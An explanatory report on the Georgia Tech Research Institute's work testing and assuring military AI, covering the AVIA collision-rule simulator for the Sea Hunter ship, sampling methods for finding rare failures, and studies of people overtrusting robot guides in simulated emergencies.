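# Georgia Tech Research Institute: testing and assuring military AI

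## What is GTRI, and why is military AI hard to test?

The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) is a nonprofit organization in Atlanta that does applied research for government and industry. It is part of the Georgia Institute of Technology, a public university, and began in 1934 as the university's Engineering Experiment Station. Its engineers build radars, electronic-warfare equipment and sensor prototypes, mostly for military use, though they also work on poultry houses and wastewater for the state of Georgia. Since at least 2008, some of them have worked on how to test machines that make their own decisions.

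GTRI has more than 3,000 employees and eight laboratories, and does over $919 million of research a year, according to Georgia Tech's January 2026 news item *Rusty Roberts Receives Top Test and Evaluation Award*. GTRI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists $964 million for fiscal year 2025, but that is the value of new contracts won, not of research done that year. GTRI names the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) as its largest sponsor and national security as its primary mission, though the annual report doesn't give the military share as a percentage.

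GTRI has been a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) since 1995. The Pentagon gives universities' research organizations this status so that they maintain essential technical skills over the long term and advise it without commercial conflicts of interest. It can award them contracts without competition. GTRI lists missile systems, networks and cyber operations among its core competencies as a UARC. Its main sponsor in that role is the Army's aviation and missile center at Redstone Arsenal, Alabama. GTRI's chief of staff ranked it as the Army's largest UARC and the second largest of all 14 (McBride, 2022, *USAF HBCU UARC Industry Day*).

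### Testing, checking and assuring

Test and evaluation (T&E) means running a system under chosen conditions and judging whether it is fit for use. For example, a company that wants to sell a robot lawn mower might run it on wet grass, on slopes and around garden chairs, then decide from the results whether it is fit for sale.

The specification might require the mower's blades to stop within a second of someone lifting it. Timing the blades is verification, which checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system does what its users need, such as cutting the lawn without hurting the owner's cat. A mower can pass verification and fail validation if its specification doesn't cover cats. Engineers call the two checks together V&V.

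AI assurance is the wider job of gathering evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use, and keeping that evidence current. If the company sends new obstacle-recognition software to every mower overnight, last spring's tests no longer cover the software the mowers are running.

### Why ordinary testing falls short

In 2025 the Pentagon published two guidebooks for its test teams on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February and deals mainly with machine learning, in which a model learns a procedure from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September and covers machines that act in the physical world without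 continuous human control. The Pentagon treats the two subjects separately because autonomy means handing a task to a machine, while AI is one way to carry out that task. For example, a drone that flies itself by hand-written rules is autonomous but uses no machine learning.

Conventional testing works because physical systems mostly behave smoothly. An aircraft's performance, for example, changes gradually within the range of altitudes, speeds and weather in which it may fly, so testers can measure it at a modest number of points and estimate the rest. Where behavior does change abruptly, testers can usually predict this from theory. They know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound, and from research on human conversation that two-way voice links degrade sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. The Department of Defense acknowledges that for most machine learning,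 no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur.

The most obvious difficulty is the number of situations a system can face. With a human at the controls, testers could rely on the operator to adjust to much of this variety, such as fog or a stray vehicle. An autonomous system has to make those adjustments itself, so testers have to examine them. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors, eight terrain factors and seven types of background clutter, such as pedestrians and wildlife, as well as enemies and teammates. It estimates that the possible combinations number in the billions to trillions. If each of the first 25 factors had only three settings, there would be 3²⁵ combinations, about 847 billion, and a simulator that ran one per second would need nearly 27,000 years to run them all. Many of those combinations would be impossible or practically identical, but excluding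 them would still leave too many to test.

When there are too many conditions to test, testers have long used a set of statistical methods called design of experiments to choose a small, informative sample. These methods assume that a system's response between two tested points is close to its response at those points. Machine learning models can violate that assumption. For example, a detector might find a truck at 400 and 500 meters but miss it at 450. The Department of Defense concludes that the standard methods tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are and to miss their worst failures. It wants average and worst-case performance measured separately, possibly using designed experiments for the average and, for the worst case, an adversarial search that uses each result to choose the next test.

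Repeating a test may not give a clear result either, because a model can give different answers under conditions that look identical, even when its software contains no randomness. Testers on an outdoor range can park the truck in the same spot and fly the same path, but the light will have shifted and the camera will record slightly different pixels. The February guidebook uses the word "brittleness" for cases where a very small change in input produces a sharply different output. A failure that appears once may therefore be very hard to reproduce for diagnosis.

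Learned models are also harder to inspect than older, rule-based AI, which the Pentagon treats as "just software" because a person wrote the rules and another person can read them. A computer-vision model may hold hundreds of millions of learned numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Its behavior depends on what its training examples included and what they left out. Some models also do things that nobody trained them to do. The Pentagon cites ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs, which it says somewhat surprised the developers. It describes the testing of such generative models as still in its infancy, and its 2025 guidebook leaves most of the subject to later editions.

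Finally, test results go out of date. Some systems can keep learning after deployment, so a result describes them only as they were when tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, a change that might be barely noticeable until the mission crosses brown ground. Such a system can also lose its training for rare but important events because it so seldom meets them. The Pentagon says this kind of learning is not yet widespread. Ordinary software updates are a more immediate problem because they can arrive weekly or even daily, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires new checks after changes to make sure critical safety features still work. Testers then face a conflict, which the guidebook acknowledges, between delivering results fast enough to be useful and working carefully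 enough to be believed.

The two guidebooks offer many partial remedies. Testers should join a project while its requirements are still under discussion. Mathematical proof can sometimes set an upper limit on a model's error. Simulation can cover conditions that no test range could reproduce, provided somebody has checked the simulator against reality. According to the September guidebook, no single method could supply enough evidence, so teams should combine analysis, simulation, proof and live trials into one argument that the system is safe and effective. This is AI assurance as defined above. The Department of Defense says it does not claim that its methods are sufficient to guarantee success.

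### The 2008 roadmap

GTRI was working on this problem seventeen years before those guidebooks. In July 2008 it announced a one-year, $430,000 contract to draw up a roadmap for testing unmanned and autonomous systems in the air, on the ground, on the sea surface, underwater and in space. The money came through the Army's White Sands Missile Range for a program of the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that invests in test technology and ranges. In Georgia Tech's press release *GTRI Wins Contract to Support Test & Evaluation of Unmanned Systems* (2008), GTRI engineer Lora Weiss described the task as working out what needed testing, how to test it, and when.

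In 2008, most unmanned vehicles followed a joystick or preset waypoints, and the more independent ones were research prototypes, such as the entrants in the robot road races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But Weiss had already identified a problem that more test runs alone do not solve. In Defense One's *Georgia Tech tests unmanned systems* (2008), she explained that a vehicle that makes the correct decision in a test may have used sound logic, or may have been right by chance and get it wrong next time. To tell the two apart, testers need some record of how the vehicle decided, and small vehicles have little room for recording equipment. In 2025 the Pentagon still described the internal workings of autonomy software as hard to observe and measure.

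It is unclear what became of the roadmap. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Valerdi and colleagues, 2010) still described it as an expected product of the project. The paper's account of an August 2009 workshop at Fort Hood, Texas, suggests why the Pentagon wanted one. Military testers there complained that their colleagues were inexperienced, that they had no body of knowledge on testing autonomous systems, and that evaluators did not know which data they needed and so asked for all of it.

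In June 2010 Tenorio, an analyst supporting White Sands, presented slides on a Pentagon roadmap for testing unmanned systems, with a schedule running to September of that year (Tenorio, 2010). He labeled it a work in progress, to be released only after the Test Resource Management Center had formally vetted it. The roadmap may have continued GTRI's project or been a separate effort that succeeded it. No finished roadmap seems to have reached the public.

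The closest thing to a published result is *The System Engineering and Test (TSET) Approach for Unprecedented Systems*, a September 2009 journal article by Weiss and two GTRI colleagues, Roberts and Cross, one of them the institute's director. The article cites the contract announcement but does not present the roadmap. They argued that military testing had grown out of a sequential process of writing requirements, building the system, and then checking it against each requirement. That order makes little sense for a system with no predecessor, because nobody knows at the start what it will be able to do or how troops will use it. They proposed that testers join early experiments, give developers the same validated tools that the official tests would later use, and judge whether a machine's actions were reasonable instead of only marking each requirement as passed or failed.

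Weiss and colleagues' main example was the Predator drone. It went from concept to deployment in under 30 months and was in high demand for its live video, yet an official evaluation found it neither operationally effective nor suitable. They thought earlier experiments might have caught many of its faults. But the article reports no trial of their approach on the Predator or anything else, and they conceded that the tools it required did not yet exist. The article also doesn't say who decides whether an unscripted action was "reasonable", whereas a pass/fail requirement at least defines what is acceptable in advance.

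The central recommendation has held up well. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook lists early involvement of testers first among its new approaches, and the September one treats the move from sequential to continuous testing as an overarching challenge. This doesn't prove that Weiss and her colleagues influenced the Pentagon, since many other people were calling for earlier testing in 2009, including several they quoted. The Pentagon was still urging the change sixteen years later, which also suggests that it is harder to make than to propose.

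It is harder to tell how much work GTRI does on AI assurance now. The January 2026 news item credits Rusty Roberts, a co-author of the 2009 article, with leading an institute-wide testing initiative that still supports the Test Resource Management Center, but its examples are radars that imitate enemy missile defenses. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Georgia Tech Research Institute* includes "Trusted AI for National Security" among five strategic pursuits at GTRI. The 2025 annual report names no AI assurance program, and the AI work it lists is electronic warfare, logistics, and research on trust and human-centered design in AI adoption. However, the report is a short brochure for general readers, and GTRI does much of its work out of public view, so the report is weak evidence of what the institute does. The only AI project it describes at any length is SatisfAI, a card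 game in which players take turns as judge and decide how much of a real-world task they would hand to a machine. The choices include "No AI", "Assistant" and "Surrogate", and the other players try to guess the judge's answer.

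## How does GTRI test an autonomous vehicle's decisions before it is used?

The testing tool GTRI has described in the most detail publicly is a simulation tool called AVIA (Autonomy Validation, Introspection, and Assessment). GTRI built it with DARPA's support for the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) program, which produced the crewless ship Sea Hunter. A crewless ship must still obey the international collision regulations, the rules of the road at sea. AVIA tests the ship's autonomy logic, the software that uses information about its surroundings to make decisions such as when to turn or slow down.

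Almost everything public about AVIA comes from one news article, GTRI's *AVIA Provides Test, Evaluation for Autonomy Systems* (2016), which relies mainly on research engineer Miles Thompson. GTRI doesn't seem to have published a technical paper on the tool, so many details beyond its main steps are unclear.

### From scenario to diagnosis

AVIA begins by generating scenarios from more than 45 parameters, including the sea state, what the ship's sensors can do, and the number and types of other vessels. It also accounts for nearby land, which can block the ship's way out. AVIA randomizes the starting conditions and can add unexpected events. For example, Sea Hunter might be crossing a strait in choppy water when a fishing boat suddenly changes course.

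The tool feeds each scenario to the ship's real autonomy logic, the software that would steer it at sea. Only the ship's surroundings are simulated. AVIA can simulate a dozen or more other vessels, and it runs many scenarios in parallel and faster than real time. GTRI's first target was to complete 1,000 one-hour scenarios, or about 42 days of simulated time, in under 24 hours. It met that target in the program's first year. We can't tell from the target how fast each simulation ran, because 42 simulations running in parallel at normal speed would also take about a day.

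AVIA then scores whether the ship assessed its situation correctly and whether it responded appropriately. In 2009, Weiss and colleagues left open who decides whether a machine's actions are reasonable. For ships, the collision regulations at least provide a written standard, but they require action "in ample time", which a scoring program has to convert into a number of minutes. GTRI has not published its scoring rules.

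Instead of reading a thousand results, testers can ask AVIA to show only the unusual ones. To find the cause of a fault, the tool reads data from inside the autonomy logic at several "tap points". Suppose the ship passes too close to the fishing boat. The repair depends on where the fault occurred. If the radar missed the boat, the fault is in sensing. If the radar detected it but the software classified it as a buoy, the fault is in perception. If the software identified the boat correctly but turned the ship the wrong way, the fault is in behavior.

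Tap points also help detect when a vehicle makes the correct decision by chance, a problem Lora Weiss raised in 2008. For example, a ship might steer safely around a fishing boat that it has mistaken for a buoy. The perception data would show the error if AVIA checks perception in runs that end well. It may do so, since GTRI added more perception measures after the first year. Weiss was AVIA's principal investigator, and she and her colleagues had already called for fast simulation of many scenarios and for tools that show the states of a system's components. Of the work made public, AVIA comes closest to testing those ideas.

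When AVIA finds a problem, it can automatically create more scenarios to investigate it and run them alongside the original 1,000. This last step came in the later years of the three-and-a-half-year program.

### Choosing a thousand tests

Even two settings for each of 45 parameters would give 2⁴⁵ combinations, about 35 trillion, so AVIA runs only a sample, which it selects by Latin hypercube sampling.

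The example below uses two parameters. The rows are bands of wave height, and the columns are bands of another ship's speed in knots.

| Wave height | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 m | | Test 1 | | | |
| 1–2 m | | | | Test 2 | |
| 2–3 m | Test 3 | | | | |
| 3–4 m | | | | | Test 4 |
| 4–5 m | | | Test 5 | | |

Testing every square would take 25 runs. Latin hypercube sampling uses five, placed so that each row and column contains exactly one. Five random runs would leave at least one band of wave height untested about 96% of the time. The method works the same way with more parameters. With 1,000 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 1,000 slices and places one run in each.

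A Latin hypercube repeats fewer runs than a full grid when some parameters turn out not to affect the result. *Space Filling Designs for Modeling & Simulation Validation* (Yi, Miller and Avery, 2021) gives an example with ten parameters at three settings each, which takes 59,049 runs in a full grid. If only five of the parameters affect the result, just 243 of those runs are meaningfully different, and the other 99.6% are repeats. In a pure Latin hypercube, no two runs fall in the same slice of any parameter's range, so the runs remain distinct even when the irrelevant parameters are ignored.

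GTRI says that this kind of sampling can cut test time by a factor of ten, but doesn't say compared with what. The baseline can't be a full grid, since a tenth of 35 trillion is still 3.5 trillion. If it is random sampling, a tenfold saving is plausible for estimating the ship's average performance, especially if each parameter mostly has its own separate effect, but not for finding rare failures.

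### Looking for rare failures

Thompson estimated that among billions of possible combinations, probably only a few thousand could cause a problem, or roughly one in a million. At that rate, 1,000 random runs have about a 0.1% chance of hitting even one of them. Testers would need about 3 million runs, or eight years at 1,000 a day, for a 95% chance.

Covering each parameter evenly does little to improve those odds. Suppose the danger arises only when six parameters all fall within a particular tenth of their ranges, which again happens one time in a million. A Latin hypercube of 1,000 runs puts exactly 100 runs in the dangerous tenth of each parameter's range, but the chance that at least one run combines all six is still no more than 0.1%. The small grid has the same weakness, since Test 5 has the highest waves and Test 4 has the fastest ship, but no test has both.

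A badly chosen Latin hypercube can be much worse. Yi and colleagues show one whose runs all lie along the diagonal, which satisfies the rule but leaves most of the space empty. On the wave-and-speed grid, rougher water would always come with faster ships, so testers couldn't tell which had caused a failure. They recommend versions of the method that also keep the runs well apart. GTRI doesn't say which version AVIA uses.

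The follow-up runs therefore matter more than the original thousand. Suppose the ship has a near miss whenever three particular parameters of the six are in the wrong tenth of their ranges. This happens one time in a thousand, so the first 1,000 runs have about a 63% chance of producing a near miss. If the next 1,000 runs hold those three parameters fixed and vary the rest, they have a 63% chance of finding the full failure. Together the two rounds succeed about 40% of the time, against 0.2% for 2,000 random runs. This idealized case assumes that AVIA flags the near miss and works out which three parameters caused it. GTRI hasn't explained how the tool chooses its follow-up runs.

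Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory have made the search itself the main method. Their Range Adversarial Planning Tool uses optimization to explore the situations an autonomous system may face. They chose this approach because test ranges can carry out only a very limited number of live tests. But this search also relies on near misses, and neither tool has anything to guide it toward a failure that has none around it.

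Thompson's statistical reasoning also depends on failures not being isolated. He assumed that the same input produces similar but slightly random outputs, and that testers could measure this variation at selected points to put bounds on performance everywhere. That works if the ship behaves much the same between those points. Machine learning can break this assumption, and so can ordinary rules. Under the collision regulations, for example, a one-degree change in bearing can reverse which ship has to give way. A ship that approaches from the right is crossing, and Sea Hunter has to give way to it. If the ship approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind directly sideways, it is overtaking and has to give way to Sea Hunter.

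Thompson acknowledged that testing would leave some bad combinations undiscovered, but argued that the ship would be less likely to encounter them. This argument is reasonable for ordinary traffic but less reassuring for a warship, because an enemy who learns of a dangerous combination can create it on purpose.

### How closely does the simulation resemble the sea?

Everything so far assumes that the ship would succeed or fail at sea as it does in the simulator. AVIA has an advantage because it runs the ship's actual software, but it only approximates the radar returns, the waves and the behavior of other captains. If the simulated fishing boats always hold a steady course, for instance, no number of runs will show how the ship copes with one that changes course.

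GTRI met this problem when it competed in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Its AI pilot placed sixth of eight in simulated air combat, and the winner then fought a human pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset. According to GTRI (2020), its engineers interviewed fighter pilots, translated what they learned into mathematics, and trained the AI by rewarding it for doing something right. The AI also learned behavior that nobody had taught it. Eric Squires, one of the project's leads, was pleased by this and considered the simulator a very good place to try out ideas, but he said there was "still a gap between our simulated environment and live flight".

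Pilots had told GTRI that the key to a dogfight was to get behind the opponent and stay there. The winning AI, from the company Heron Systems, instead flew at its opponents head-on and shot at them, which is hard to do and which fighter pilots don't typically try. It also beat the human pilot. Squires took this as a sign of how capable the AI was, but the tactic may have worked partly because nobody dies in a simulated collision. GTRI doesn't settle the question, though it notes that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality and that the result might have been different in their own setting.

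The comparison with AVIA is imperfect because an AI pilot that trains in a simulator has many chances to learn the simulator's quirks, while AVIA examines software that other engineers wrote. But if those engineers keep correcting the software until it passes AVIA's scenarios, they may be fitting it to the simulator too.

The usual remedy is to compare the simulator with real trials. Yi and colleagues recommend studying a simulation across the whole range of its intended use, then comparing it with live data wherever such data exist. They treat validation as a measurement of how far the two differ under various conditions rather than a yes-or-no verdict. A simulation validated for one use isn't automatically valid for another. Thompson claims that GTRI could readily adapt AVIA to any autonomous vehicle. Much of the code might transfer to a truck, but evidence that the simulated sea was realistic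 wouldn't validate a simulation of driving on land.

GTRI has not published any comparison between AVIA's predictions and the ship's behavior at sea. In 2016 it was exploring a trial in which the real ship would sail on open water while AVIA fed simulated vessels to the ship's autonomy logic. This would test the logic's decisions with a real hull, engines and waves, while any collisions with those vessels would be simulated. The ship's radar would still need a separate test of whether it could detect real vessels. There is no public information on whether GTRI ever ran such a trial.

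### What became of AVIA and the ship

DARPA and the Office of Naval Research began testing Sea Hunter's sensors and autonomy at sea in October 2016, a month after GTRI's article. Between February and September 2017, the ship passed three increasingly difficult tests of whether it could follow the collision regulations in realistic conditions, according to DARPA's *ACTUV "Sea Hunter" Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018). DARPA then handed the ship over to the Office of Naval Research.

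DARPA's announcement doesn't mention AVIA, and GTRI has not disclosed how many faults the tool found or whether anyone fixed them, so it is unknown how much AVIA contributed. Leidos, the company that led the ship's construction, also ran more than 26,000 simulations of its own and tried the software on a 42-foot boat before Sea Hunter's launch.

In 2026 Sea Hunter took part in the international naval exercise RIMPAC and sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously between Pearl Harbor and San Diego, according to a Leidos press release in Seapower Magazine, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). A second Leidos ship, Seahawk, has joined the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group, which left San Diego for the Middle East in late September. The acting Navy Secretary called it the first carrier strike group to deploy with a large unmanned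 surface vessel, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026).

Leidos counts 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation" across all its vessels and software, from more than a decade of work. AVIA could simulate that many hours in two weeks, which is the best argument for such a tool. Thompson's standard was that autonomous ships should be at least as safe as crewed ones, which very rarely collide on the open sea. An hour at sea is better evidence than a simulated hour, but 14,000 are too few to show that the ships meet this standard. Even if "safe" means no collisions at all, 14,000 hours without one show only, with 95% confidence, that collisions happen less than about once in 4,700 hours, or six and a half months of continuous sailing.

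There is no public sign that GTRI still uses AVIA, or that the test ranges GTRI hoped to supply ever installed it. GTRI's most prominent recent autonomy project involves building a system. In August 2026 the Army chose GTRI as weapon systems integrator for an autonomous launcher, according to the U.S. Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026).

AVIA's approach would also be harder to apply to some of the AI that the Pentagon is now adopting. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods require a system's possible behavior to be limited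 enough that a sample can represent all of it. A ship avoiding collisions roughly meets that condition, because engineers can list the sea states, sensors and nearby vessels. An AI agent chooses which sources to consult and which tools to use, and may remember earlier sessions, so testers can't list the equivalent of those 45 parameters in advance.

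## How does GTRI try to ensure that people trust a model only when they should?

Tests can show where a model works and where it fails, but this helps only if users rely on the model accordingly. Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability warrants, and overtrust means relying on it more than that. A sonar operator who accepts every detection from a model that is wrong a fifth of the time overtrusts it, while an operator who ignores a model that is nearly always right trusts it too little.

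GTRI has worked on the models and studied the people who use them. Its public accounts of the work on models mostly describe methods without results. Its best-known study of people is a 2016 experiment in which volunteers followed a robot through smoke.

### Building a model that deserves trust

In March 2024, GTRI (2024) said it was working with the Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The two were developing ways to make machine learning dependable enough for uses where a single error could be catastrophic. Jessica Inman, a senior research scientist at GTRI, argued that engineers should design for trustworthiness from the start instead of "tacking on security" to a finished model.

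GTRI first wants to assess the quality of the training data, before a model learns from it. Its next concern is what the model learns. Inman gives the example of older image-recognition algorithms that seemed good at identifying fish. In a picture of a fisherman holding a trout, they responded to the hands and the water in the background instead of the trout. Such a model could do well on a test of similar photographs and then miss a trout on a fishmonger's counter.

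GTRI is working on a method to reduce, but not eliminate, the influence of features that a model relies on too heavily. Keeping some influence makes sense because water, for example, is some evidence of fish. GTRI is also exploring whether to remove unnecessary features from the inputs and add targeted synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that fill particular gaps. For the fish classifier, these might be images of trout on ice with no hands visible. But artificial images can have telltale features of their own, and a model may learn those instead.

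GTRI measures robustness as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each identify 95% of the vehicles in clear photographs, but in light haze one drops to 93% and the other to 60%. The first is far more robust. Inman wants developers to show mathematically that a model will behave as expected within a certain range of input conditions. This would establish at least part of its operating range, the set of conditions in which it has been shown to work well enough to use. Her undated Georgia Tech staff page, *Jessica Inman*, lists formal verification, or mathematical proof about software, among the research subjects of a group in the division she now leads.

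### Three ways to explain a model

Even a carefully built model has limits, and its users need some way to recognize them. Inman listed three approaches.

- **Uncertainty classification** estimates how far to rely on the model for a given input. A vehicle detector might be confident about a truck in daylight and flag a truck under camouflage netting as doubtful.
- **Deep learning introspection** examines how data passes through the network, to find out why it reached its answer. The purpose resembles that of AVIA's tap points, and it bears on the Pentagon's principle that AI should be traceable. It is harder here because a neural network has no labeled stages for sensing, perception and behavior.
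- **Counterfactual demonstrations** show the options that the system rejected. If a route planner sends a convoy over a ridge, an officer could look at the valley road it turned down and ask whether a human would have done the same.

Software can also use uncertainty estimates before a person sees any answer. If it detects that an input lies outside one model's operating range, it can send the input to another model. Inman said this could keep false alarms low for every model in the system.

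In an invented example, a model that looks for cyberattacks receives 10,000 harmless inputs. It raises false alarms on 1% of the 8,000 inputs of a familiar kind and 20% of the 2,000 unfamiliar ones, for a total of 80 + 400 = 480. If the unfamiliar inputs go instead to a second model with a 2% false-alarm rate, they produce 40 false alarms, and the total falls to 120.

The reduction in false alarms depends on the software recognizing unfamiliar inputs. If it catches only half of them, the total is 300. This is a concern because neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence when inputs are unlike those in their training data. Reducing false alarms also doesn't help if the second model misses more attacks.

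Even perfect routing wouldn't make each alarm trustworthy. Suppose ten real attacks arrive along with the 10,000 harmless inputs, and the system catches all ten with or without routing. Routing would raise the share of alarms that are real from one in 49 to one in 13. An operator should investigate those alarms, but most would still be false. To know this, the operator needs to know how rare attacks are as well as the models' error rates.

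GTRI's account of the NSA work gives no measured results, such as false-alarm rates before and after routing or a test of the damping method. Inman and her colleagues don't seem to have published a paper with these results either. Some may be secret, given the sponsor. The methods are sensible, but without results outsiders can't judge how well they work.

### A platform for repeatable testing

A related GTRI project aims to standardize how organizations train and test models. The project is a machine learning operations platform, a set of tools for managing a model from development to use in the field (GTRI, 2024). Jovan Munroe, one of the project's leads, said that teams often train and test models piecemeal, so nobody can repeat the process. GTRI first paid for the work from its internal research funds, and an unnamed government sponsor began funding it in fiscal year 2024.

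Repeatable tests are necessary for calibrated trust, since a user can't rely on a score that nobody can reproduce. But the project's other lead, Austin Ruth, hopes that fighter jets and warships will eventually label data and retrain their models on board to improve them during combat. Test results would then go out of date during a mission, and so would a pilot's sense of when to trust the model. The platform could reduce this problem by retesting each new version before the pilot uses it. GTRI doesn't say whether it would do this, or who would check labels made during combat.

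### Following a robot through smoke

Inman also said, "We don't want operators to just blindly trust the algorithm." GTRI researchers had already found that people might readily do so. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent fire after watching it make mistakes. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for part of the work.

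For GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's true purpose. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteer read with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot, now lit up, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the volunteer had come in.

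GTRI's release reports the 42 volunteers as one group, but they took part in a main experiment and three small follow-ups. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, an undated set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, gives most of the numbers. In the main experiment, a robot first guided 13 people efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route, and all 26 then followed it in the emergency. The researchers started with 30 people, according to Ubergizmo (2016), but excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two more stayed in the conference room.

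The researchers then tested worse robot failures. Five people met an "immobilized" robot and six received "incorrect guidance", which leaves five of the 42 for a third condition, "broken robot". In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two of the six squeezed past the furniture and went in, two stood beside the robot until a researcher fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. Wagner's slides summarize the follow-ups only as "Most People Follow the Robot".

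Paul Robinette, who ran the study for his doctorate, had expected the robot's mistakes to make people trust it less, as they had in earlier online experiments. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), people had to find their way out of a simulated maze against the clock and could choose to use a robot guide. After one round with a poor guide, about half reported trusting it less. The researchers suggested that in the later study, under the time pressure of the smoke, the robot had become an authority figure.

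### Was it overtrust?

The main result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it first appears. The robot pointed to a real exit, away from a smoke-filled hallway. Even after it got lost on the way to a conference room, a volunteer could reasonably assume that someone had programmed it with the locations of the fire exits. The dark room test is better evidence because the robot was plainly wrong. Four of the six people in that test failed to leave safely, but six is a very small sample.

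The main experiment can't show how much the robot's earlier mistakes mattered either, because everyone followed it in both groups. Even with 13 out of 13 people following it, the true rate could be as low as 79%, at 95% confidence.

The volunteers may not have believed the fire was real. Wagner's slides report low scores for realism, and anyone who saw no danger risked nothing by following the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers raised this possibility too. They added that young students may trust technology more than other people do, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment.

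A military radar operator trains on a system for months and has procedures and colleagues to consult, whereas the volunteers in the 2016 experiment had known the robot for a few minutes. These differences could make the operator better at spotting the system's errors or more used to accepting its answers, but we can't tell which from that experiment.

### What later studies found

Wagner later left GTRI for Pennsylvania State University, where much of the follow-up took place. His slides also describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017) that avoids one weakness of the smoke study, because its subjects didn't know they were in an experiment. Soon after students had received a security warning, a robot asked them to let it through a secure door. When it had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Of the 15 students who said afterward that they had considered it might be carrying a bomb, 13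 let it in.

Other results show less trust in robots. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) put people recruited online into a simulated office, where a robot led them in a figure eight before an emergency began. A crowd then ran one way while the robot pointed the other. When the robot gave no message, 12% of participants followed it and 78% followed the crowd. The difference may be due to the crowd, since the volunteers in the smoke had nobody else to follow, or to the fact that these participants were sitting safely at a computer.

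Physical tests of robot-guided evacuation are rare. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner could name only one from outside his own group's research, in which the robot influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow it. He argued that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies. It is difficult to stage a convincing emergency when people know they are in a study, which is partly why his group turned to virtual reality, according to *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). In a 2024 talk, Wagner still held that people tend to overtrust robots, citing simulated, virtual-reality and physical experiments (abstract in University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024)). The evidence supports a narrower claim, that some people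 will follow a robot they have good reason to doubt, though how many depends heavily on the setting.

### Soldiers and a model of a soldier

In May 2024, Georgia Tech announced a Pentagon-funded project, led by GTRI, that is closer to military use. According to Georgia Tech's *Nunn School Researcher Joins DoD-Funded Team to Explore Military AI-Human Teams* (2024), the project tests AI that helps the military make decisions when people have too much information and too little time. The researchers planned to model a human-AI team and measure how well skilled operators work with the AI, which would address a limitation of the smoke experiment, which relied on students. Margaret Kosal, a Georgia Tech professor of international affairs and former Pentagon adviser, joined to work on the legal and ethical questions.

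One component is a "digital twin" of an operator, a computer model of a person that is supposed to help human teammates perform better. Georgia Tech doesn't explain how. The twin might predict when an operator is overloaded, so that the AI could hold back less urgent messages. It could also stand in for the operator in thousands of simulated trials, but then it would have to make human mistakes, including overtrust. GTRI's research suggests that this would be hard. People at a keyboard turned away from a faulty robot, while people in a smoky hallway followed it, so a twin built from the first group's behavior would have badly mispredicted the second's.

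The project doesn't seem to have published any results. GTRI also has a permanent group that works on such questions, the Human Centered Engineering Division. GTRI (2025) said the division was preparing to help Pentagon program managers meet requirements to plan for a system's users and to rate how ready the system is for them.

### Can explanations correct overtrust?

GTRI's work with the NSA treats explanation as essential to trust. But an explanation can raise trust without making it better calibrated, as in Nayyar and colleagues' experiment. They gave the robot four messages. A plain request to follow it raised the share who did so from 12% to 22%. Adding "because I am a robot", which explains nothing, brought it to 25%, though neither increase was statistically significant. "Because I am an emergency robot" brought it to 32%, and "because I know the closest exit" to 44%. The two exits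 were equally far away, so the most persuasive explanation gave people no good reason to prefer the robot's exit to the crowd's.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people use AI advice. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, people relied on the AI more appropriately with explanations, but urging them to follow it more often might have had the same effect. Following the AI more often helps while it is usually right, but is little help against an enemy who has found a way to make it wrong.

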